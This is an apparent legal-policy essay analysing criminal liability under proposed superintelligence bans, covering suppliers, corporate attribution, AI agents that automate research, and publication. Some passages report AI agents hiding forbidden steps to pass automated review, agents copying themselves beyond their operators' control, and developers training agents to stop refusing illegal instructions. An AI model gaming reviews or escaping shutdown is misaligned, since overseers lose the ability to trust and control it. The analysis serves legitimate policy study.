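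The clause covers only precursor resources, so it does not currently apply to the investor or the recruiter. The home secretary could try to extend it to the investor by listing money as a precursor resource, since money is measurable and arguably essential to development. Regulations adding money would take effect without a vote unless Parliament annulled them, whereas adding a new precursor skill needs Parliament's approval. Making every investor a reporting agent should also require a vote.

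### The American bar on funding

According to Reason, Sanders and Casar's bill, introduced in September, bars anyone from funding a system with a banned trait. Their summary from earlier that month does not mention funding.

The main uncertainty is when the funding happens. The investor pays $50 million at stage 1, long before the pilot model shows a banned trait at stage 5. If "fund" means only handing over money, she may never commit the offence. If it also includes leaving the money in, a test result she has not seen could suddenly make her a criminal, and she would find it hard to sell her shares because the company is private.

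Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill on China, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321), takes a clearer approach. Section 5 would forbid Americans to knowingly hold an interest in, or lend to, certain Chinese organisations that work on AI. It expressly includes interests held through a chain of companies or through derivatives, and it would take effect a year after enactment to give investors time to sell. A ban on superintelligence could copy the bill's knowledge requirement and year's notice. It should probably leave out small indirect holdings, since people with pensions, for example, often do not choose what their funds buy.

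After the pause, the US bill would give suppliers a simple way to check a developer. According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, and Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit their plans before starting work. A cloud provider could ask to see the charter before renting out enough computing power for 10^26 operations. The founders might have obtained the charter by claiming to be building an office assistant, but in that case the provider would not be the one who lied.

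### Lessons from chip export controls

The United States already prosecutes people for supplying AI chips to unauthorized customers. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced chips to China. Under section 4819 of title 50, a person who willfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties do not require willfulness and can reach twice the value of the transaction. Under such a rule, the chip seller's $3 billion order could bring a $6 billion civil penalty, which the company would probably fear more than the criminal fine.

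The export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials publish warning signs for sellers, such as a buyer that cannot show that its data centre can run the chips. This is a good model for clause 12, which also provides for guidance on suspicion.

S. 321 would apply the section 4819 penalties to its own ban on trading AI technology with China. The bill covers anyone who willfully commits, attempts or conspires to commit a violation, "or aids and abets" one. Because "willfully" is not repeated before "aids and abets", a prosecutor could argue that a helper need not have acted willfully. The definitions are a bigger problem, because the bill would prohibit exporting to China any intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI, and it defines intellectual property to include every copyrighted work. Read literally, this would make it a crime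 to mail a statistics textbook to Shanghai.

The actual prosecutions have concerned much clearer conduct:

- **California.** In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China without licences. Their company had allegedly sent more than 20 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia.
- **Florida.** In November 2025 prosecutors announced charges against four people over 400 Nvidia A100 chips that had allegedly reached China, and further shipments that officials had stopped. The group had allegedly bought them through a sham property company. One defendant, Brian Raymond, was accused of supplying the chips from Alabama.
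- **Texas.** Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors charged two other men and said that workers had relabelled chips with the name of a fake brand.
- **New York.** In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion in sales to a company in South-East Asia, and dummy servers set out to deceive inspectors.

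At $30,000 a chip, the Texas case involved roughly 5,000 chips, a twentieth of the example company's order. Only the New York case is on a similar scale.

Fake labels and dummy servers are strong evidence that the defendants knew they were breaking the law. The example company's suppliers might leave no such evidence, because they would be selling ordinary goods to a domestic customer under its real name. Export officials can also inspect shipments at the border, but goods sold between two American companies don't cross one. A ban would therefore have to require new paperwork, such as a signed statement of purpose for every large order. A buyer who lied on the statement would give prosecutors the kind of evidence they had in Texas, and a seller who honestly relied on it would have a defence.

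### Signs that the rules go too far

If supplier liability were too broad, lawful customers would probably lose service well before anyone was wrongly convicted. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts, because it feared penalties if any of them handled criminal money. Many families in Somalia depended on those firms. In 2018 Congress passed a law against websites that promote or facilitate prostitution. The law applied only to sites that did so intentionally, but Craigslist still decided the risk was too great and closed its American personal ads within days, including those from people looking for a date.

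Cloud providers would have similar reasons for caution, particularly under the US bill, whose sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty" for entities that violate it. A hospital training a model to read scans brings a provider little revenue and uses the same chips as the founders, so the provider might refuse the job or demand a guarantee the hospital could not afford. University groups, new companies and foreign researchers would probably suffer most, because they have no long record with the provider.

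Too many suspicion reports would be another sign. British banks and other firms file more than 850,000 reports a year about possible money laundering, and they file many of these mainly to protect themselves. Inspectors might find the founders from a few hundred reports about computing power, but 100,000 reports would make the founders harder to find.

Officials could measure both effects. Large providers could report how many customers they turned away because of the ban, and the home secretary could publish the share of suspicion reports that led to an inspection. If refusals of customers using far less than 10^24 operations rose, the obvious remedy would be to exempt supplies below a fixed size, unless the supplier wanted to help build a superintelligence.

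## Dividing liability between a company and its people

Many defendants in superintelligence cases would be companies. A company has no mind, so a court can find that it intended to build a superintelligence only by treating a person's intention as the company's. American and English law differ on whose intention counts.

### Whose intention counts as the company's

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which railway managers gave a sugar company illegal rebates on freight charges. The railway objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The court replied that companies carried on nearly all interstate commerce, and that Congress could hardly control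 it if companies were immune from punishment.

A company can be convicted even if it told its staff to obey the law. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the hotel company's conviction for an illegal boycott of suppliers, even though the employee who threatened one of them had disobeyed his instructions.

An American court can also add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report them. The First Circuit held that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. But prosecutors had to prove willfulness separately, for example by showing that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

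Combining what different employees know would help a prosecutor prove that a developer was reckless. If the testing team knows that each model deceives people more often than the last, and the engineers know that the next run will be ten times larger, the company knows both facts. It would not help to prove an attempt, because at least one person must intend to build a superintelligence, and combining the aims of several people who want an office assistant does not produce that intention.

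English law used to be much narrower. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised cheap washing powder but had only full-price packs on the shelf, because the manager had failed to check. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and another person was at fault. The House of Lords held that the manager was "another person" because he was not part of the company's directing mind and will. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* explains that, after a 2018 case against Barclays, a person is the directing mind only if they have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant function, so even a chief executive may not qualify.

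This rule favoured large companies. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), acknowledged that prosecutors could easily identify the one or two directors who ran a small firm but struggled when a large one spread responsibility widely. In December 2023 the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act made companies liable for economic crimes by their senior managers. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that provision and has covered every kind of offence since 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

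Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits an offence within their actual or apparent authority, even if the company gains nothing. Good compliance procedures are no defence. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. By May 2026 prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the rule, so the courts have yet to decide how far down a company's hierarchy it applies.

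ControlAI's draft has no rule for attributing a crime to a company, but section 250 would supply one. Suppose a research director secretly aims to build a superintelligence while everyone else thinks the company is making office software. He has no authority to commit crimes, but according to another law firm, Anthony Collins, it is enough that he was authorised to carry out that type of act. Starting training runs is his job, so the company could be liable for his crime.

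The table shows whether a company would be guilty if only one person there wanted a superintelligence and went far enough to commit an attempt.

| The only person with the intent | American federal rule | Directing mind | Section 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Guilty | Guilty if the board has left training decisions to her | Guilty |
| Research director | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
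| Junior engineer | Guilty if the engineer meant to benefit the company | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Section 250 is the best of these rules for a ban. Nobody can carry out a training run costing billions without a senior manager's help, so the rule covers any project large enough to matter. It also does not make a company liable when a junior engineer misuses a few chips overnight.

### Failing to prevent a crime

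British law has another way to make companies responsible for junior staff and contractors. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament has since created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud.

A ban could include an offence of failing to prevent the development of a superintelligence. This offence would give a large developer a reason to control who can start a training run and to investigate what its contractors do with its chips. It would add little against the example company, where the founders are the offenders and the company is guilty anyway.

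Copying the fraud offence exactly would be a mistake, because it applies only to large organisations. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, an organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. A start-up with $5 billion, no sales and 200 staff meets only one, so the offence would not apply to it. For AI, the computing power a company controls would be a better measure of size.

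### The responsible officer

American law sometimes punishes executives for violations they neither committed nor wanted. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in a Baltimore one in 1971. Park said he had given the problem to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence.

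Park's fine was $250. Courts have since imposed harsher sentences. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not proved that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

This rule fits attempt badly, because attempt requires intent, and an executive who fails to read a report is not thereby trying to build a superintelligence. If Congress combined the two rules, an executive could face 20 years in prison because of an employee's intention that she did not share. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court treated a possible ten-year sentence as a sign that Congress had meant to require a guilty mind, so judges would probably resist reading a statute to combine the rules unless its text were very clear.

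The responsible-officer rule would suit lesser duties, such as filtering training data or reporting a large run, because an executive can make sure that staff do these things. Many British statutes have a milder version, which makes a director guilty of the company's offence if it happened with the director's consent or connivance or, under some statutes, through the director's neglect. ControlAI's draft has no such provision and relies on clause 22 instead.

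### Life imprisonment, fines and forfeiture in the UK bill

Clause 17 of ControlAI's draft provides for life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a maximum fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage applies once turnover passes £180 million. The daily fines for a continuing offence are additional. Clause 18 is meant to apply the same penalties to automated AI research and any other listed accelerant.

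The fine is weakest against a company like the one in the example. If it has no sales, it faces at most £18 million, or roughly half of 1 per cent of the $5 billion it raised. A large technology company could also reduce its exposure by running the project through a new subsidiary with no turnover, because the draft bases the fine on the convicted company's turnover, not its group's. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same two figures but can count the whole group's revenue. The drafters could copy that and add a third limit based on the money spent on the project.

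Forfeiture would cost the example company far more. After a conviction, the court must seize and destroy the project's weights, data, software, research records and hardware. Read literally, this rule requires destroying 100,000 chips worth $3 billion, which a hospital or university could have used.

The clause is also not limited to the offender's property. A court might have to destroy a cloud provider's machines even if the provider honestly believed it was renting them to an office software company. A better clause would require destruction only of weights, code and records, let the court sell ordinary hardware to approved buyers, and give innocent owners a right to be heard.

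### Four people at the example company

The chief executive is one of the founders who signed the paper, so she wants a superintelligence. She is guilty of conspiracy at stage 1, and of attempt once the project has gone far enough. The research director has read the paper and chooses the experiments in order to carry out its plan, so his position is much the same. A British court sentencing either of them would have to consider their control over the project and whether they had senior decision-making authority.

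The junior engineer ran the 40 scaling experiments at stage 3 without seeing the paper. She is innocent under the ordinary law of attempt or complicity because she thought she was improving an office assistant.

Clause 22 of ControlAI's draft could make someone liable for running experiments that contributed to the company's offence. That person has a defence only if they can show that they did not intend to contribute, had no reasonable way of knowing that they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

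The second condition makes the first almost redundant, since a person who could not have known about a crime can hardly have intended it. It also makes carelessness enough for liability. If an employee's colleagues joked at lunch about building a machine god and she never asked what they meant, a jury might decide that she could have known. The maximum sentence is life in prison, the same as for the chief executive.

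An English court might soften the clause by reading "show" to mean that the engineer need only produce some evidence for the defence, which prosecutors would then have to disprove. The House of Lords read a drugs statute that way in *R v Lambert* (2001). But prosecutors would need to disprove only one of the defence's three conditions, so a careless engineer would still be guilty.

The board member voted against the main run and lost, so she has not agreed to the crime or tried to commit it. Clause 22 could still apply to her if she stayed on and approved the electricity budget, or if a court thought every director was "partly responsible" for what the company did. She could not use the defence, because the minutes recording her objection prove that she knew about the run.

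Her safest course is to report the company, and clause 24 would require the home secretary to set up a scheme to protect whistle-blowers. The scheme would have to grant immunity from prosecution "under this Part" to people who act in good faith and take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But the clause is in Part 4, on enforcement, and the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3, so the immunity might not cover the crime she is worried about. Replacing "this Part" with "this Act" would fix this.

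Clause 22 needs a larger change. Parliament could limit it to people with senior decision-making authority, which clause 17 already defines for sentencing. The junior engineer would then be guilty only if she met the ordinary tests for helping a crime. A director who objected to the project and promptly reported it should have a complete defence.

### Blaming the staff

A company accused of a crime has an interest in presenting it as one employee's work. Tesco escaped conviction by blaming its shop manager. In 2017, after Volkswagen had admitted cheating on diesel emissions tests, an American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had cooperated with investigators, to 40 months in prison. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, the following year, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

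Junior staff are easy to blame for a training run because their names are on the code and job logs, while executives may have discussed its purpose only in meetings. Investigators should therefore find out who approved the spending as well as who typed the commands.

Prosecuting only the company would be a mistake too, because executives might treat a fine as a business expense. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers that charging a company should not replace charging the individuals responsible, and that it is normally better to try them together.

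British prosecutors would have fewer options than in a bribery case. They often settle bribery cases through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company pays a penalty and accepts conditions to avoid a conviction. Slaughter and May note that Parliament did not extend these agreements to the other crimes that section 250 covers. If Parliament made the superintelligence offences eligible, prosecutors could demand the weights and regular inspections within weeks. The agreements should not protect the executives who planned the project.

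### Who pays the fine

As the railway argued in 1909, shareholders pay a company's fine. This is fair enough for an investor who read the founders' plan and invested because of it. It is harder to justify for someone whose pension fund owns a little of every large technology company, though she too would have shared the profits if the project had succeeded.

A more serious problem is that fines may not deter the founders of a start-up. Suppose they think they have a 10 per cent chance of building something worth $1 trillion. Their expected gain is $100 billion, 20 times the $5 billion they raised. By the time of the trial they will have spent most of the $5 billion on chips and electricity, so no court can collect a fine large enough to outweigh the gain. John Coffee, an American law professor, called this the deterrence trap in a 1981 article. Fines are therefore more useful against established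 companies, which have other businesses to lose. For the founders of a start-up, prison is a stronger threat than a fine.

### Dissolving the company

The US bill relies on a much more severe penalty for companies. Sanders and Casar promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

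The sponsors' summary mentions no smaller penalty for companies, although it covers breaches of the temporary pause as well as the ban. A company that misjudged a run and slightly exceeded 10^25 operations could face the same penalty as one that secretly built a superintelligence. Prosecutors might hesitate to seek that penalty, particularly against a company with thousands of employees and millions of customers. A scale of fines for lesser breaches would make enforcement more likely.

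Dissolution is also hard to undo. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and nearly all of its staff left, many of them for rival firms. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. A ban should delay dissolution until the appeals are over, and stop the company from training models in the meantime.

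Andersen's staff took their skills and clients to other firms, and an AI company's staff could do the same. When a company dissolves, a liquidator normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and the partly trained weights might be its most valuable asset. If the example company dissolved on day 30 of the main run and the authorities had not first seized the weights, a new firm with a clean record could buy them, hire the researchers and complete the run.

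Founders might dissolve their company. The Crown Prosecution Service warns that a company may go into liquidation to avoid enforcement, and that prosecutors cannot normally charge a dissolved company unless a court first restores it. They can still charge the people who ran it, and can ask a court early on to freeze the company's assets.

A court should therefore secure every copy of the weights before it dissolves the company. It should also be able to stop convicted executives from running another AI developer. English courts can already disqualify a person from acting as a company director for up to 15 years after a serious conviction connected with managing a company. The junior engineer should remain free to work elsewhere, even though she may remember how the stage 4 algorithm works. A new employer that used the algorithm to continue the founders' project would commit its own offence.

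## Assigning responsibility when AI systems do the final work

At stage 7, the example company's AI agents design, train and test the successor system. If the successor turns out to be a superintelligence, no engineer or executive will have performed the last step. The agents cannot be guilty of the crime, because criminal law applies only to people and organisations. The founders could therefore argue that nobody committed it.

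Courts rejected a similar argument long before anyone built a computer.

### Crimes committed through an innocent agent

In *R v Michael* (1840), which Lexplug's *People v. Acosta* summarises under the wrong name, Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son. She gave his nurse about an ounce of laudanum, a poisonous preparation of opium, and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night as medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Several days later, while the nurse was out, her five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, Michael argued that the nurse's son had caused the death. The judges treated the boy as Michael's instrument and held her guilty of murder.

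The boy was an innocent agent, someone without criminal responsibility whom another person uses to commit a crime. Oxford University Press gives the example of a postman who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb. The sender is the principal offender, not an accomplice, because the law disregards the innocent agent's part, as vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* explains. This matters for AI because software cannot commit a crime, so if the founders were merely its accomplices, nobody would be guilty.

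Similarly, section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code makes a person accountable for the conduct of an "innocent or irresponsible person" if he causes that conduct with the mental state the offence requires. Software is not a "person" under the Code, so the section does not literally cover AI agents. But a prosecutor could treat the agents as the defendant's equipment, just as Peaslee would have been responsible for the fire if he had lit the candle in his workshop.

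It would still be safer to write into a ban that a person who uses an AI system to do something has done it himself. In 2007 the Law Commission proposed a statutory version of innocent agency that would apply to a person who "intentionally caused" the agent's conduct, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Participating in Crime*. A ban that also punishes recklessness would need wider wording.

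### Whether launching the agents is an attempt

John Stonehouse, a British MP in financial trouble, took out life insurance for his wife's benefit and faked his own drowning off Miami in November 1974. Police found him in Australia a month later. His wife knew nothing of the plan and had not claimed the money. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Stonehouse* (1978), the House of Lords upheld his convictions for attempting to obtain the insurance money by deception.

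Lord Diplock reasoned that Stonehouse had done everything physically in his power and only had to avoid detection. He had "crossed his Rubicon and burnt his boats", in words quoted by Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Law on Attempts to Commit Offences in New South Wales*. Taking out the policies had been mere preparation. Innocent people would take the remaining steps, with his wife making a claim and the insurers paying it.

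On this reasoning, founders who want a superintelligence attempt the crime when they launch agents that need no further help. Launching the agents after building them is like faking the drowning after taking out the policies. Stage 7 could therefore satisfy even the old last-act rule. The main run at stage 6 would usually fail that rule because engineers have to keep the run going. Automating the work makes the founders' own last act come earlier, perhaps months before a superintelligence could exist.

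One weakness of the comparison is that Stonehouse's wife only had to fill in a form, whereas the agents may have to make discoveries that no human researcher has managed to make. A defence barrister would argue that launching the agents starts a research project, and that research is preparation whoever does it. This argument is strong if the agents must first find a method that works, but much weaker if the pilot run has already tested the method and they only have to scale it up. The founders may also have kept a step for themselves, such as releasing the money for more chips.

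The jury would decide whether launching the agents was an attempt, so a judge could not rule that every launch is one. In Stonehouse's case, the trial judge told the jurors that the facts, if proved, amounted to an attempt, and most of the Law Lords thought he should have left that decision to them. If legislators want launching the agents to count, they should name it in the ban.

### When the agents choose the route

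Suppose the chief executive who wants an office assistant tells the agents to improve it, and they choose a line of research that leads to a superintelligence.

She has not attempted to build a superintelligence, because she did not intend to. Innocent agency attributes the agents' conduct to her, but it cannot supply the missing intention. The agents' own goals cannot supply it either, because the rules on corporate crime require the intention of an employee or a senior manager, and an AI agent is neither. Founders who did want a superintelligence could not use the same defence. Michael was guilty even though the laudanum reached her baby through a child she had not chosen and in a dose she had not specified.

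The answer is less clear if she foresaw the result without wanting it. If she was certain of it, she could be guilty of an attempt, as she could be if she started a fully automated training run. If she put the chance at 30 per cent, prosecutors could instead charge her under the reckless branch of the UK bill for launching the agents, without needing the doctrine of innocent agency.

She might also argue that the agents' choices broke the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for somebody else, because the user was an adult who freely chose to inject it. She could say that an agent which compares dozens of research plans and picks one is more like the heroin user than the five-year-old. A court would probably reject this, since the rule protects the free choices of people. Accepting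 it would also give developers more protection as their agents became more capable.

California has removed a version of this defence from civil cases. Baker McKenzie's *Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a state statute stops defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. A criminal ban could copy the rule, but prosecutors would still have to work out what happened. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on civil liability, warns that agents create long, branching and partly opaque causal chains. That difficulty is a good reason to base liability on conduct, as clause 7 of ControlAI's draft does, instead of on the finished system. Attempt liability requires no result, so prosecutors would not have to trace one back through thousands of software decisions.

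### Proposals to hold the AI responsible

In 2010 the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy set out three models for crimes involving AI. In the first, the AI is an innocent agent and the person using it is the offender. In the second, a programmer or user is liable for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, even if they did not intend it. In the third, the AI itself is guilty if it meets the ordinary requirements of conduct and mental state.

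The first model fits the founders. The second would cover the chief executive, but it requires only negligence, which is too low a standard of fault for an offence that carries life imprisonment. The third would achieve almost nothing here, because a court can already order the destruction of an AI system's weights without convicting the system, and if the agents had produced a superintelligence, supporters of a ban would not expect it to submit to punishment.

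Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch took the third idea seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and concluded that punishing an AI would be coherent but that smaller changes to the law would achieve most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. They suggested, among other things, designating a human who is responsible for the system. That would suit stage 7, where a ban could require the company to name an executive with the power to stop the agents.

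Recent writers have also focused mostly on the humans. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that laws based on intention may leave the use of AI unpunished, because AI agents do not have intentions as people do. They would hold the people behind the agents to objective standards of behaviour. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025) raises the same difficulty for prosecutors, and Gervais and Nay (2026) discuss the resulting "responsibility gap" in *The Phantom Agent*.

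Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an AI system's features as evidence about the people who built and used it. A court would examine how the system pursues goals, how well it predicts consequences and what safeguards it has, and then divide the blame among developers and users. If the company's agents kept rejecting cheap improvements to the office assistant in favour of research on general abilities, investigators would have reason to ask who had set the agents' goals. But a jury should not treat the agents' behaviour as proof of what an executive wanted, because developers often get behaviour they did not ask for.

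A different approach places legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for "Law-Following AIs" that would refuse illegal instructions. Such agents could protect the chief executive from her carelessness. The founders would train their agents to stop refusing, so the ban would need to make that training an offence.

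### How much AI research AI already does

Stage 7 is closer to current practice than it was a year ago. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying AI-assisted research at Anthropic. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

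The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. This would be a problem for a prosecutor under the US bill, which bans systems able to "greatly accelerate" AI research, because a factor of 1.1 is small and the best evidence for a higher one may be a trade secret.

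In another experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Humans chose the faults, the tests and the rules. Five agents at a time then spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, writing the code and training the models.

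The researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced humans for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

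These agents were repairing small models, not designing their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* still describes agents that build and train new models as a future development.

### How routine approvals defeat the material autonomy test

Under clause 6(3) of ControlAI's draft, AI agents that shape their own research have "material autonomy" unless a person specifies or approves their goals and methods before each material stage.

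The experiment by Chen and colleagues would probably meet this test. The agents chose the methods, and another AI system reviewed and approved their code before each training run. If the draft became law, anyone who ran the same experiment in Britain could therefore be committing the accelerant offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, even though the experiment's purpose was to make models safer.

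The researchers could avoid this by having a person approve each method. They monitored 1,601 agent runs. Spending 20 minutes on each would take a reviewer more than 13 weeks of work, compared with under nine hours at 20 seconds each. Clause 6(3) does not distinguish between these reviews, so a company in a race would have a strong reason to choose the faster one.

The company might not need 1,601 signatures. On the first morning an executive could approve "any method that raises the assistant's test scores", and the company could argue that she had approved every stage in advance. A prosecutor would reply that each stage needs its own approval, which is the more natural reading. But the draft does not define a material stage, so the company could describe all of stage 7 as a single material stage.

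Clause 5(4) addresses this problem for precursor skills by discounting human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" or too slight for meaningful control. Clause 6 has no such wording, and a defence lawyer would argue that the omission was deliberate. Parliament should add the same wording to clause 6. Investigators could then look at how long each approval took and how many proposals the reviewer had ever rejected.

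Approval should also apply only to the exact code the reviewer saw. Chen and colleagues imposed this rule on their agents, so any edit required a fresh approval. They still found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the runs, or about 38, and in some of these the agent had hidden a forbidden step so that its method would pass automated review. A human reviewer with 20 seconds would be unlikely to notice such a step. A reviewer who checked carefully and was still deceived should not be guilty, and the requirement of intention in clause 14 would probably protect her.

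### Failing to stop the agents after a warning

The law could instead punish people for leaving the agents running once they know of the danger. Criminal law seldom punishes a failure to act, but it does when the accused created the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire, though by accident, and then done nothing about it.

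The chief executive would be in a similar position if tests showed that her agents were heading towards building a superintelligence and she let them continue. In England this could not be an attempt, because the 1981 Act requires "an act". The Model Penal Code's definition of attempt includes omissions, so she could be guilty under the Code if she had a legal duty to stop the agents and believed that they would otherwise succeed.

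ControlAI's draft deals awkwardly with failures to act. Clause 36 defines "action" to include a failure to act, but the main offence refers to "activities". Clause 8 requires the court to consider any failure to act on warnings or test results when deciding whether someone was reckless. That helps to prove the reckless offence, but it does not clearly create a duty to stop.

A separate offence could apply to anyone who has the power to stop an AI system, receives a defined warning and does not stop the system within, say, 24 hours. The table shows what this offence would add if the person ignores the warning.

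| State of mind when launching the agents | Attempt | Reckless offence in the UK bill | Failing to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a superintelligence | Guilty, possibly from launch | Guilty if the risk was substantial | Guilty |
| Wants an office assistant but is certain of a superintelligence | Guilty under the Model Penal Code; an English jury may infer intent | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wants an office assistant and puts the chance at 30 per cent | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
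| Has no reason to expect a superintelligence | Not guilty | Probably not guilty at launch | Guilty |

Under the new offence, the jury would not have to settle the difficult questions of what the developer wanted at launch and how the agents reached their result. Its weakness is that it depends on the warning, which may be ambiguous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer who received such an opinion could not tell whether she had to switch anything off. The duty should begin with a formal notice from an official or a test result that the regulations specify in advance.

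Developers could also avoid warnings by not looking for them, so the law would have to require regular testing. Even 24 hours may be too long to allow for a response. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates, with much uncertainty, that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. At that rate, a company that took two weeks to respond would do about 20 weeks of ordinary research before responding.

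Finally, the executive may be unable to comply if the agents have copied themselves to machines she does not control. She should have a defence if she took every reasonable step to stop them. The law should therefore impose a separate penalty on anyone who launches the agents without a working means of shutting them down.

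## Deciding whether publishing AI research can be a crime

Suppose the company posts its stage 4 algorithm online, with a paper explaining how it works. Other developers, including some the authorities don't know about, can now get the same result with half the computing.

Under the ordinary rules, publishing is probably not a crime. Finding the algorithm was preparation for the main run, but publishing it does not advance that run and helps the company's rivals. The author is an accomplice only if a reader goes on to commit a crime, and under the Model Penal Code only if the author wanted that to happen. Most researchers publish to get credit for a result and know little about who will use it.

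The bills could change this. Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft covers people who recklessly facilitate a superintelligence, and it has no exemption for publishing. A researcher charged with intentionally facilitating one cannot argue that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The draft mentions freedom of expression only when it defines an AI system's ability to manipulate people. In the United States, the penalties for attempting to get round the ban would also apply to attempts to get round the pause, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. If an author advertised the algorithm as a way to stay below 10^25 operations, prosecutors could argue that this was such an attempt.

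### Research restrictions in the MIRI draft agreement

Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with research directly. It restricts four kinds:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that greatly increase its abilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed
- methods for training a model across many sites, or for evading the agreement's computing limits
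- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body's research division would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that governments must monitor it, and could change the categories as the technology changed. Governments would have to stop prohibited research within their borders, punish people who did it, and avoid assisting it themselves, including by teaching or publishing it. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would be exempt if it did not advance general abilities.

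It is unclear whether the stage 4 algorithm is restricted, because halving the computing needed may not be a "dramatic" reduction. The exemption is also hard to apply in advance. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, tested it mainly on machine translation. An official reading the paper then could reasonably have classified it as work on an application.

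### How better algorithms defeat a fixed limit

The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research, because the computing needed for a given result has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it halves about every seven and a half months. The table shows how repeated halvings would reduce the computing needed for the example company's main run.

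| Halvings | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 116-day run | Time at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 100,000 | – |
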